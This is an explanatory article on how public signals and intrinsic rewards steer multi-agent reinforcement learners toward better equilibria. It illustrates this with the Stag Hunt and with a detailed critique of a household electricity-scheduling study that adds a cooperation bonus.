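# Public signals and intrinsic rewards as ways to steer learning agents toward coordination

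## Learning agents, games with several stable outcomes, and two ways to influence them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists traffic-light control, bidding and energy use among the field's applications. In many such settings, the agents can settle into more than one stable outcome. Some of these outcomes are much better for everybody than others, and nothing in the learning process guarantees a good one. The question of which outcome the agents reach is called equilibrium selection.

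A designer who cannot dictate the agents' choices still has some influence over which stable outcome they reach. One option is a public signal, which is information that every agent can observe, such as a price, a clock or a record of past behaviour. Another is an intrinsic reward, an extra term that the designer adds to the reward an agent learns from. How either works depends on the structure of the game and on how the agents learn.

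### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this in machine learning terms, with the payoff as the reward in an environment that lasts one step. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

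A social dilemma is a game in which individual incentives conflict with the common benefit. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

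The difficulty in a coordination game is instead that there are several equilibria, and players do well only if their choices fit together. The usual example is the Stag Hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt stag or hare. One hunter can always catch a hare alone, while a stag is worth more but takes two hunters to catch. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives the payoffs as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

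| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other player hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. If the other hunts hare, stag yields 0 and hare still yields 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but they may not reach it because hunting stag risks getting 0, while hunting hare guarantees 3.

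Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs (3 each for cooperation, 2 each for defection, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for the victim) and continues it after every round with probability 0.6, so it lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose players can only defect always, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Two players who use the second strategy earn 7.5 each on average. A constant defector who meets one of them earns 7 and leaves the other player with 4, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. Each strategy is now an equilibrium when both players use it, as in a Stag Hunt. The household scheduling game in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) also has a single equilibrium when households play it once and additional, cooperative ones when they play it repeatedly.

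### The 3/4 threshold and basins of attraction

Let *p* be the probability that the other player hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 4*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 3 regardless, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. A player who has no idea what the other will do and sets *p* at 1/2 expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare.

The threshold depends on every entry in the table, including payoffs that nobody receives at either equilibrium. If a lone stag hunter got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 2/3, and with a payoff of 2 it would fall to 1/2. Joint stag hunting would still be worth 4 in both cases, but it would require less trust.

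*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the threshold to show where learning leads. Suppose each player starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt stag, makes the best choice given that belief, and then revises the belief toward what it saw. If both start above 3/4, both hunt stag, their beliefs rise, and they keep hunting stag. If both start below 3/4, both hunt hare, their beliefs fall, and they keep hunting hare. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process leads to it.

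In a square that plots the two players' starting beliefs, both beliefs exceed 3/4 in only 1/16 of the area, and both fall short in 9/16. In the remaining 6/16, only one player's belief exceeds 3/4, and the result depends on the details of the learning rule, particularly on who adjusts faster. The region that reliably leads to the better equilibrium is therefore smaller than the one that reliably leads to the worse. A designer can change where the learners settle by changing their starting beliefs or by moving the 3/4 threshold.

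### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learner follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It adjusts the policy to increase its return, the sum of the rewards it collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The closer the factor is to 1, the more weight future rewards get.

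Q-learning works by keeping an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent moves this estimate part of the way toward what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent received, *s′* its new situation, *γ* the discount factor and *α* the step size. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, which is called exploration. A Stag Hunt with a single choice has no next situation, so the term with *γ* drops out. Suppose an agent's estimates are 3.2 for stag and 3 for hare, and its step size is 0.1. If it hunts stag once and its partner doesn't join, the estimate for stag falls to 3.2 + 0.1 × (0 − 3.2) = 2.88. This is below the estimate for hare,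 so the agent switches to hare.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to higher returns more probable. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that hunts stag with probability *x* earns 4*xy* + 3(1 − *x*) on average if its partner hunts stag with probability *y*. The slope of this expression in *x* is 4*y* − 3, so the method increases *x* exactly when the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. This threshold is the same as before, although the agent has no explicit belief about its partner.

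A basin of attraction can therefore be measured by running the learners from different starting policies. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) does this for a Stag Hunt, using a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative outcome from 27.0% of these starting points. With the same payoffs, a learning rule that also accounts for how the other agent learns reached it from 42.6%.

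For theoretical work it is often easier to replace individual learning steps with a smooth flow. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, describes a population in which strategies that earn more than the average grow in share:

$$\dot{x}_a = x_a\left[u_a(x) - \bar{u}(x)\right]$$

Here $x_a$ is the share of strategy *a*, $u_a(x)$ is its current payoff, $\bar{u}(x)$ is the population's average payoff, and the dot denotes the rate of change. If *x* is the share of stag hunters, the Stag Hunt equation is $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4x-3)$. At a share of 70%, the rate is −0.042 and stag hunting declines, while at 80% it is +0.032 and stag hunting spreads. The share stays constant at 0, 3/4 and 1, but 3/4 is unstable, so any small deviation from it grows and the population moves toward 0 or 1.

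The replicator equation also describes how some agents learn. Garrido-Merchán restates a theorem by Börgers and Sarin about cross-learning, a simple rule under which an agent raises the probability of the action it has just taken in proportion to the payoff it got. With small enough steps, agents that use this rule follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. For a version of Q-learning in which the agent picks better-valued actions more often but never exclusively, the equation gains a second term that pulls the policy toward equal use of all actions, with a strength that depends on a parameter called the temperature. In the Stag Hunt above, for two agents with identical policies, a temperature of 0.2 shifts the boundary between the basins from 0.75 to about 0.83. At a temperature of 1, the stag equilibrium disappears, and the agents settle at hunting stag about 6% of the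 time. Exploration helps a single learner find better actions, but here it makes each agent a less reliable partner, and hunting stag requires a reliable partner.

Regret offers a different way to judge a learner, by hindsight. Over *T* rounds it is the gap between what the best single action would have earned against the others' actual choices and what the agent did earn:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\right]$$

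In this formula, $a^t$ is the combination of all players' actions in round *t*, and $a_{-i}^t$ is the other players' actions. An agent that hunts stag for 100 rounds with a partner who joins in 60 of them earns 240. Hunting hare every round would have earned 300, so the regret is 60. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero. This guarantee is useful for the individual but weak for the group. For example, two agents that always hunt hare have no regret, because switching to stag would have earned each of them nothing while the other hunted hare.

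### The moving target and the safe outcome

An independent learner learns only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. If the other agents never changed, it would face an ordinary single-agent problem, and the standard guarantees would apply. But they are learning too, so each agent faces what Wong and colleagues call a moving-target problem, in which the best policy changes whenever the other agents' policies do. An agent's earlier experience also becomes outdated as the others change their behavior.

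In the Stag Hunt, learning agents tend to shift toward hunting hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to doubt. When the penalty for hunting stag alone is large enough, even a slight suspicion that the partner will not show up makes an agent choose hare. The partner then has reason to hunt stag less, which confirms the suspicion. Early in training, the suspicion is also correct, because all the agents act more or less at random.

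Persistent noise also favours hare hunting in the long run. Garrido-Merchán models a Stag Hunt in which the lone hunter gets 1 and one agent at a time revises its choice, usually for the better but sometimes by mistake. At a moderate level of noise, the pair spends 85% of its time at joint hare hunting and about 12% at joint stag hunting. As mistakes become rarer, the share of hare approaches 100%. If the lone hunter gets 0 instead, the share of hare at the same moderate noise level is about 98%. More training does not help, because these figures already describe the long-run behaviour. Skyrms finds the same tendency in large populations, where chance variation can move a population from hare to stag and back, but when the variation is small, the population spends almost all of its time hunting hare.

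This tendency depends on the learning rule and the conditions, and several results show the opposite. Skyrms describes a small group in which agents also learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters find one another and do well, and the hare hunters switch to stag if agents imitate whoever does best and do so slowly compared with how fast they change partners. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, construct a rule under which players with low payoffs experiment more. If all players are equally sensitive to payoffs, the rule favours the equilibria in which the worst-off player does best, which in the Stag Hunt means hunting stag. Risk aversion also affects the outcome. In a Stag Hunt that unfolds over many steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports team returns near 60 for learners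 with little risk aversion and near 20 for strongly risk-averse ones, which settled on hare.

All these remedies require control over the learning algorithm or which agents interact. When agents have separate owners, or run standard software that nobody wants to rewrite, a designer may be able to influence them only through what they observe and the rewards they receive.

### Changing what agents observe

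A signal can affect what agents do even when it has no bearing on the payoffs. An agent that sees the signal can make its action depend on it, and if the others do the same, their actions become correlated in a way that independent choices cannot match.

The standard illustration is a traffic light. In *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026) consider two drivers who approach an intersection and either go or stop. Each outcome has a cost for each driver, and lower is better. If both go, each has a cost of 5. If both stop, each has a cost of 1. If one goes and the other stops, the first has a cost of −1, which is a gain, and the second a cost of 1. A light picks one driver at random, with equal probability, to go and the other to stop. The driver with the green light knows that the other has red, so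 going costs −1 and stopping would cost 1. The driver with the red light knows that the other is about to go, so stopping costs 1 and going would cost 5. Neither gains by disobeying, so the light works without enforcement.

This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their actions on signals from a common source and none gains by deviating from the recommended action. With the light, each driver's average cost is 0. Without it, the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy is for each to go with probability 1/3. Each driver's average cost is then 1, and both go one time in nine.

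How much a signal can achieve depends on what each player sees. In Garrido-Merchán's version of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each earns 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. If neither swerves, both earn 0. In a Nash equilibrium, the two drivers together earn at most 9.33. A mediator who draws "both swerve" half the time, and each of the two one-sided outcomes a quarter of the time, raises the total to 10.5, provided that each driver learns only their own instruction. If the draw were public, a driver who saw "both swerve" would go straight and earn 7 instead of 6. In a game that players face only once, a fully public signal can therefore only switch the group among Nash equilibria. That is enough for many purposes, including the traffic light, which also shares the benefit of going first equally.

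Some learners reach correlated play without a mediator. If every agent is a no-regret learner, the long-run pattern of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every agent's swap regret, a stricter measure, also vanishes, the pattern approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Neither result determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

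The Stag Hunt poses a further difficulty for signals, because a signal can break a symmetry without making a partner more trustworthy. If the agents see a coin land on red or blue before each hunt, they learn a separate habit for each colour, but the threshold is still 3/4 for both, and ignoring the coin and always hunting hare is still an equilibrium. A record of the partner's past hunts can build trust because it is evidence about *p*. An agent that sees nine stag hunts in the last ten has grounds to put *p* at 0.9 and hunt stag too.

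Signals that don't directly affect payoffs can still influence agents while they are learning. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms (2002) lets players in an evolving population exchange such signals before a Stag Hunt, and finds large changes in the sizes of the basins of attraction. These changes occur because the signals carry information temporarily, as the population moves toward an equilibrium, so an observer who looked only at the final state could conclude that the signals had no effect.

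### Changing the reward

An extrinsic reward is the payoff the game gives an agent. An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to that payoff. The agent learns from the sum of the two, while the game's payoffs stay the same.

If each agent in the Stag Hunt receives an intrinsic reward *b* whenever it hunts stag, whatever its partner does, its expected reward for hunting stag, including the bonus, becomes 4*p* + *b*, and the threshold falls from 3/4 to (3 − *b*)/4. With a bonus of 1, the threshold is 1/2, and the region in which both starting beliefs lie above it grows from 1/16 of the square to 1/4. A bonus of this size leaves both equilibria in place and moves only the boundary between them. With a bonus above 3, stag is the better choice even against a partner who never hunts it, so joint hare hunting is no longer an equilibrium of the game that the agents are learning.

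An added reward can thus do more than speed up learning, but potential-based shaping is a known way to prevent that. It assigns a number to each situation, for instance a higher one the closer a hunter is to the stag, and adds the discounted change in that number to the agent's reward at every step. The agent gains a bonus by moving closer and loses it by moving away, so over a whole episode the added rewards cancel except for a part that depends on where the agent starts and ends. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that these rewards don't change a single agent's best policies, and a 2011 extension by Devlin and Kudenko showing that they don't change the set of Nash equilibria when several agents learn. They can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

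Rewards that depend on other agents' actions or payoffs have no such guarantee. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns from the sum of both payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each player, mutual defection is worth 2, and an outcome where only one cooperates is worth 5. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other player does. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision but insists that designers report it as a change to the problem, because the agents have solved a different game from the original. The total reward agents learn from is therefore also a poor measure of success. For example, a lone stag hunter with a bonus of 1 records a reward of 1 even though its payoff in the game is 0.

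The difference between a coordination game and a social dilemma matters when the designer wants to withdraw the bonus. In the Stag Hunt, agents that have learned to hunt stag together have no reason to stop when the bonus ends, because they still get 4 and would get only 3 by switching. A temporary bonus can therefore have a permanent effect, as long as exploration does not push the agents back across the threshold. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more again as soon as the bonus ends. A signal does not help there either, because defecting earns more whatever the recommendation.

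## Household electricity scheduling: a bonus computed from public demand and prices

Isuri Perera, Frits de Nijs and Julian Garcia, of Monash University, study software agents that schedule household appliances for their owners. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, they add an intrinsic reward that favours taking turns at the popular hours. An agent can compute this bonus from public data on total demand and electricity prices, without knowing other households' appliances or preferences.

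### The dilemma in dollars

The smallest example in the paper has two households, each with one appliance that draws 5 kW for ten hours. Both would like to start in hour 2 of the day. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour while total demand stays within 5 kW. Above that, all electricity costs $10 per kilowatt-hour, including the first 5 kW. If both households start in hour 2, each pays $500. A household can start later, but each hour of delay costs $30 in inconvenience.

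Suppose one household waits an hour. The two appliances now overlap for nine hours instead of ten, which saves that household $25 on electricity, but the delay causes $30 of inconvenience, so its total cost rises from $500 to $505. Its neighbour also saves $25 without waiting. Each further hour of delay has the same effect until, after ten hours, the appliances no longer overlap. The household that waited then has a cost of $550 and the other $250, for a total of $800 instead of $1,000. But waiting always costs a household more than it saves, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to start in hour 2.

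The $800 outcome, which the paper calls socially optimal, is optimal only if we count just the two households. The price steps in the example come from generators' bids. The grid operator uses the cheapest generators first, and the bid of the last one it needs sets the price for everybody. If the bids equal the generators' running costs, supplying both households at once costs $750, and the cheaper generator keeps the other $250 as profit. Separate schedules cost $500 to supply and cause $300 of inconvenience, for a total of $800. Moving to separate schedules therefore benefits the households partly at the generators' expense, and it loses $50 overall unless a lower peak also saves money on power lines and power stations, which the example leaves out.

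The researchers also built a larger version from Australian data. Each household has several appliances, each with a duration, a power requirement, and an earliest, a preferred and a latest start time. The preferred times are based on household electricity records from 2012–2013, and the prices on 396 days of generators' bids from 2021 and 2022. As a benchmark, a solver with full information chose all the start times to minimise total cost. In the decentralised version, each household had its own policy-gradient learner, which used the day's price table to choose start times and was trained to reduce that household's cost.

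Across 130 test days, the highest cost that six independent learners produced was more than double the highest cost under the central plan. These two worst cases may come from different days, so comparing them doesn't give the typical gap. The comparison also mixes the effects of selfish incentives and imperfect learning, neither of which applied to the central plan's solver. To separate the two, the researchers reduced the problem to a game with two players and two actions.

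### Taking turns

In the reduced game, each household either runs its appliance at its preferred start time (PST) or moves it to another time. The entries below are costs, so lower is better, and the row player's cost comes first.

| | Other stays at preferred time | Other moves away |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at preferred time** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + *p* |
| **Move away** | 1 + *p*, 0 | 2 + *p*, 2 + *p* |

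The table measures costs in units of the extra cost of running at the same time as the other household, which was $250 in the dollar example. It leaves out the $250 that a household pays for electricity in any case, so running alone at the preferred time has a cost of 0. Moving away cost $300, or 1.2 units, which makes *p* equal to 0.2. If both households move, they run at the same time again, and each bears that extra cost as well as the inconvenience of moving.

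The parameter *p* measures how far the inconvenience of moving exceeds the saving from avoiding a collision. When *p* is above 0, each household does better by staying, whatever the other does. When *p* is below 1, the households' total cost is lower if one moves (1 + *p*) than if both stay (2). The game is a social dilemma when both conditions hold.

The best outcome requires the two households to do different things, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One household has to move, and it does worse than the other. If they take turns, each bears an average of (1 + *p*)/2 per day, which is below 1.

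If the households know which day is the last, neither has a reason to take turns. On that day both will stay, so a household that moves the day before gets nothing in return, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The researchers therefore let the game continue after each day with probability *δ*, which also acts as the discount factor. They consider strategies that depend only on what the other household did the day before. Each strategy is written as three letters, with P for staying and A for moving away, which give the household's choice on the first day, its reply after the other household stayed, and its reply after the other household moved. There are eight such strategies, and the analysis concentrates on three.

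A PPP household always stays at its preferred time. A PPA household stays on the first day and afterwards copies the other household's previous choice. An APA household moves away on the first day and then copies in the same way. When PPA meets APA, the APA household moves on the first day, the PPA household moves on the second, and they keep alternating. Two PPA households never start alternating, because each copies the other's decision to stay. Two APA households do worst, because both move and collide every day.

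The following table gives the row strategy's cost against each column strategy for *p* = 0.5, a value the paper uses in its simulations. Costs are daily averages that give later days less weight. Where two numbers appear, the first is for *δ* = 0.51 and the second for *δ* = 0.95.

| | Against PPP | Against PPA | Against APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPP** | 1 | 1 | 0.51 / 0.95 |
| **PPA** | 1 | 1 | 0.507 / 0.731 |
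| **APA** | 1.245 / 1.025 | 0.993 / 0.769 | 2.5 |

Turn-taking is worthwhile for the household that moves first only if it cares enough about the next day. Against PPA, an APA household pays 1 + *p* on the first, third and fifth days and so on, and nothing on the days between. Always staying costs 1 every day. Moving first is cheaper if

$$\frac{1+p}{1-\delta^2} < \frac{1}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \delta.$$

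In the dollar example, *p* is 0.2, so any *δ* above 0.2 is enough. When *p* is below *δ*, PPA is also a better reply to APA than PPP is, so neither side of a turn-taking pair gains by going back to staying every day.

This condition conflicts with the paper's list of five equilibria, which can all hold only when *p* equals *δ*. Three are non-cooperative pairs, in which both households stay every day: PPP with PPP, PPA with PPA, and PPP with PPA. The other two are turn-taking pairs that differ only in who moves first. If *p* is below *δ*, a household that faces PPA does better with APA than with either PPP or PPA. At *δ* = 0.95, for example, it pays 0.769 instead of 1. That leaves PPP with PPP as the only non-cooperative equilibrium on the list. If *p* is above *δ*, all three non-cooperative pairs are equilibria and the turn-taking pairs are not.

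### Why patience alone may not be enough

The correction affects where learners settle. PPP and PPA households behave identically when they meet each other, so a population can contain both while everybody stays at the preferred time. Whether this mixture can last depends on how well a rare APA household would do in it. The paper doesn't give a threshold for when it lasts, but one can be derived from its matrix.

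Against a PPP household, APA moves once, gets nothing back and then stays for good. Its cost exceeds 1 by *L* = *p*(1 − *δ*). Against a PPA household, APA starts the alternation, and its cost falls below 1 by *G* = (*δ* − *p*)/(1 + *δ*). If *q* is the share of PPP in the mixture, moving first pays only when

$$q < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.51, *L* is 0.245 and *G* is only 0.0066, so APA is worth playing only if fewer than about 2.6% of the others play PPP. With *δ* = 0.95, *L* falls to 0.025 and *G* rises to 0.231, and APA is worth playing as long as fewer than about 90% do. Turn-taking is an equilibrium in both cases, but with *δ* = 0.51 even a small share of households that never reciprocate makes it a mistake to move first.

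To find where populations settle, the researchers ran replicator dynamics 1,000 times for each value of *δ*, starting each run from a random mixture of strategies. They used two populations, with members of each playing only against members of the other, because turn-taking needs one side to specialise in PPA and the other in APA. At *δ* = 0.51, most runs ended in mixtures of PPP and PPA, so every household kept running its appliance at the preferred time. At *δ* = 0.95, more runs reached turn-taking.

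If each strategy starts with a third of both populations, APA's average cost is 1.58 at *δ* = 0.51 and 1.43 at *δ* = 0.95, mainly because two APA households always collide. The other two strategies' average costs stay below 1, so APA's share falls at first even when households are patient. While some APA players remain, however, PPA does better than PPP because it takes its turn and keeps the alternation going. At *δ* = 0.95, PPA's advantage over PPP when facing APA is 0.219 per day, which is enough to reduce PPP's share and let APA recover. At *δ* = 0.51, the advantage is 0.003, and APA can disappear before PPP has declined noticeably.

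The paper also proves that the turn-taking equilibria are stable whenever *p* is below *δ*, meaning that small disturbances die out. They are still stable at *δ* = 0.51, but the slowest disturbance fades about 65 times more slowly than at *δ* = 0.95. A population can therefore be very unlikely to find a cheaper arrangement even when that arrangement is stable.

### How an agent computes its bonus

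In an earlier paper, *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2023), the same researchers based an intrinsic reward on best responses, the actions that do best against what the others are doing. The agent calculates how a rational opponent would reply to each possible change in the agent's policy, then calculates its own best response to that reply. The value of that response is the intrinsic reward. The method doesn't need a model of any particular opponent, but it does need the payoffs of the game. A household agent doesn't have these, because it doesn't know what appliances its neighbours own or how much they dislike waiting.

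The electricity bonus uses a simpler comparison, which looks back at what has already happened. An agent gets the bonus for an episode, a short run of days, if it has cooperated, if its own cost is below its average cost, and if the population's cost is below its average too. To decide whether it has cooperated, the agent looks for the schedule that would have been cheapest for itself, given everybody else's demand. The difference from what it actually paid is the cost of cooperation:

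$$CoC = \text{current cost} - \text{cost of best response}$$

The bonus then follows from

$$I = \frac{\Omega \times CoC}{R_E},$$

where *R<sub>E</sub>* is the agent's cost over the episode and *Ω* is a large constant that the designer chooses. The bonus rises with the sacrifice and falls with the agent's total cost.

The appendix gives the procedure as pseudocode, and it runs as follows.

1. For each day of the episode, the agent computes *R<sub>B</sub>*, the cost of its best response to the others' demand. If it paid more than that, it adds the difference to *CoC*.
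2. It checks that *CoC* is above 0, that the others' cost *R<sub>O</sub>* is below its moving average *A<sub>O</sub>*, and that its own cost *R<sub>E</sub>* is below its moving average *A<sub>E</sub>*. It also checks that *A<sub>E</sub>* is below *P<sub>A</sub>*, an earlier value of the same average.
3. If all four checks succeed, it calculates the bonus and trains on a modified cost, *μR<sub>E</sub>* − (1 − *μ*)*I*, where *μ* is a weight between 0 and 1.
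4. It updates both moving averages, and after every *m* updates it stores the current *A<sub>E</sub>* as the new *P<sub>A</sub>*.

Both moving averages start at *Ω*, which is large, so the first cooperative episodes can easily count as better than average. The last check in step 2 also requires the agent's own costs to be trending downward, which is not one of the three conditions in the main text.

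Total demand, prices and the day's price table are public, and each agent receives the price table as input. Each agent also knows its own appliances and preferences, which are private. It can subtract its own consumption from the total to get the demand of all the others, then use the price table to calculate what each alternative schedule would have cost. It has to search through these schedules itself. The search is short with one appliance, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of appliances, which the researchers name as an obstacle to larger experiments.

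In the two-household example, suppose the households alternate over a two-day episode. On the day a household moves, it bears $550, while its best response would have cost $500, so its cost of cooperation is $50. On the other day it runs alone at its preferred time, which is its best response. Its total for the episode is $800. With *Ω* = 1,500, which the researchers used for two agents with one appliance each, the bonus is 1,500 × 50/800, or about 94. They set *μ* to 0.01, so the cost that the agent learns from is 0.01 × 800 − 0.99 × 94, or about −85. The real cost contributes only 8 points to this figure, and saving another $100 would reduce that contribution by only 1 point.

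Such a learner mostly pursues the bonus, so it matters what the bonus measures. A positive cost of cooperation shows that the household could have paid less, but the sacrifice may not have helped anybody. If the household in the example waits eleven hours instead of ten, its neighbour gains nothing more, but the cost of cooperation rises from $50 to $80 and the bonus from about 94 to about 145. The only safeguard is that the agent's own cost must be below average. An episode that costs the agent $830 meets this requirement while the average is still close to $1,000, the cost of two uncooperative days, but fails it once the average has fallen toward $800.

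The pseudocode also has a problem with timing. Both learning experiments used *m* = 1, so the agent copies *A<sub>E</sub>* into *P<sub>A</sub>* after every update. The next check then compares a number with itself, so the test for "below" fails. Taken literally, the procedure could not give a bonus after the first update. The appendix describes *m* = 1 as resetting the moving average each time, so the actual program probably differs from the pseudocode. Repeating the experiments would require the code, which the researchers offer on request.

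### What the bonus changes in the repeated game

For the replicator simulations, the researchers used a simpler bonus that no longer depends on how much either player sacrificed. They subtracted *Ω*(1 − *δ*) from both players' costs whenever PPA meets APA and left the other entries unchanged. The factor 1 − *δ* spreads a single bonus of *Ω* over the expected length of the game.

The bonus raises the gain from moving first against PPA from *G* to *G* + *Ω*(1 − *δ*), while the loss against PPP stays the same. With *Ω* = 100, the gain is 49.01 at *δ* = 0.51 and 5.23 at *δ* = 0.95. The threshold formula then shows that, for both values of *δ*, APA is worthwhile as long as the share of PPP is below about 99.5%. The two thresholds are almost equal because the loss and the bonus both shrink in proportion to 1 − *δ*. When *Ω* is large, the threshold is close to *Ω*/(*Ω* + *p*), so the households'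 patience hardly matters.

The simulations with the bonus all use *Ω* = 100, but a much smaller bonus would also have a large effect. At *δ* = 0.51, an *Ω* of about 0.5 moves the threshold from 2.6% to 50%, and an *Ω* of about 4.6 moves it to 90%, as much as raising *δ* to 0.95 does. A designer who worries about distorting the agents' goals would want results for these smaller values too.

In another 1,000 runs for each *δ*, the populations converged to turn-taking at both 0.51 and 0.95. Each population was equally likely to end up moving first. The bonus is the same for both roles, so it makes turn-taking attractive but doesn't determine who begins. That depends on small random differences between the starting populations.

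At *p* = 0.5, the paper reports a cost reduction of about 25%. This follows from the cost table, where two households that both stay have an average cost of 1 and two that alternate have an average cost of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The table leaves out the electricity that the households would pay for anyway. If the dollar example had *p* = 0.5, each hour of delay would cost $37.50, and alternating would reduce a household's average daily cost from $500 to $437.50, or by 12.5%.

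The average also doesn't show how the two roles differ when households are impatient. The researchers find that the bonus produces turn-taking even at very low values of *δ*, and state that it leaves the pure equilibria of the game unchanged. The second claim can be true only when *p* is below *δ*. At *δ* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, the household that moves first has a real cost of 1.15 per day, more than the 1 it would pay if nobody cooperated, while the other pays 0.35. In this case, turn-taking is an equilibrium only because the agents count the bonus.

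If *p* is below *δ*, the bonus can therefore be temporary, as in the Stag Hunt. If *p* is above *δ*, then once the bonus ended, the household whose turn it is to move would do better to stay. A household might also object to an agent that raises its costs to earn a reward the household never receives, and this concern is greater when only some households use such agents.

### Two small learning experiments

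The replicator model assumes that strategies such as PPA already exist and that only their shares change. The researchers also ran the full procedure with policy-gradient learners, in two settings with two agents each.

In the first experiment, each agent had one appliance. The agents optimised only their own costs until the bonus was added, which noticeably reduced the total cost and led them to alternate. Each policy update used a batch of 10,000 two-day episodes, or about 55 years of simulated time. Real households could not wait that long for an agent to learn on the job, so it would have to train in a simulation first. That simulation would need assumptions about the other households that the bonus was meant to make unnecessary.

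Because each episode lasts exactly two days, the game has a known last day, and by the researchers' own backward-induction argument its only equilibrium is for both households to stay at the preferred time on both days. When the learners alternate anyway, it is because the bonus has given them a different game with a new equilibrium. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about choosing among existing equilibria. It also doesn't test the PPA and APA strategies directly, because the learners receive the price table as input, not the other household's previous choice.

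The second experiment, in which each agent had two appliances, bears more directly on equilibrium selection. This game has two Nash equilibria, one of which is also the cheapest outcome for the pair. Independent learners tended toward the worse equilibrium, and learners with the bonus found the better one more often. The researchers lowered *Ω* to 500 here and used batches of 2,000 episodes. They don't explain how they chose either value of *Ω*, so a designer with different appliances would have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

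Both results are cost curves averaged over a number of runs described in the appendix as sufficiently large. They have no error bars, so a reader can't tell how often the bonus failed. The researchers also didn't try the bonus on the six-household problem where independent learning had done so badly. With two agents, each has only one neighbour, and it is easy to connect a fall in that neighbour's cost with one's own sacrifice. In a larger group, each household has little effect on the average, so an agent could collect a bonus because its neighbours happened to use less electricity that day.

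### Prices that move the peak

Utilities already use a simpler public signal, a price that is lower at certain hours. This encourages households to move their consumption, but it encourages all of them to move it to the same hours.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, measured the effect in a field experiment with 202 electric cars in the Canadian province of Alberta. One group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A second group received the same rate at any hour but let an app adjust the timing, and a control group got no incentive. The researchers grouped the cars in tens, as if each ten shared one transformer, the last piece of equipment between the grid and a dozen or so homes, and measured how far charging exceeded the transformer's spare capacity.

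The cheap hours reduced overloads in the expensive period by about 70% but increased them in the cheap period by 133%. Each period covers twelve hours of the day, so the two effects can be added, and total overload rose by about 10%. The highest load on a transformer averaged 24% above the control group's. Under managed charging, overloads fell by 66% in the expensive period and did not change significantly in the cheap one, and the highest load was 17% below the control group's. The app achieved this by scheduling cars to charge at different times.

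The transformers in this experiment were hypothetical, and drivers on a real street may have more similar routines. More drivers left the managed group (20 of 70) than the group with cheap hours (9 of 70), partly because of a software problem with Tesla accounts. When Bailey and colleagues assumed that drivers who left went back to charging like the control group, managed charging still cut overloads in the expensive period by more than half.

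Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that respond to prices and found that almost all report a new peak of this kind in the local grid. But 34 of the 38 simulations among them fix the prices in advance. In reality, millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would raise the price in that hour, and some would then do better to charge at another time.

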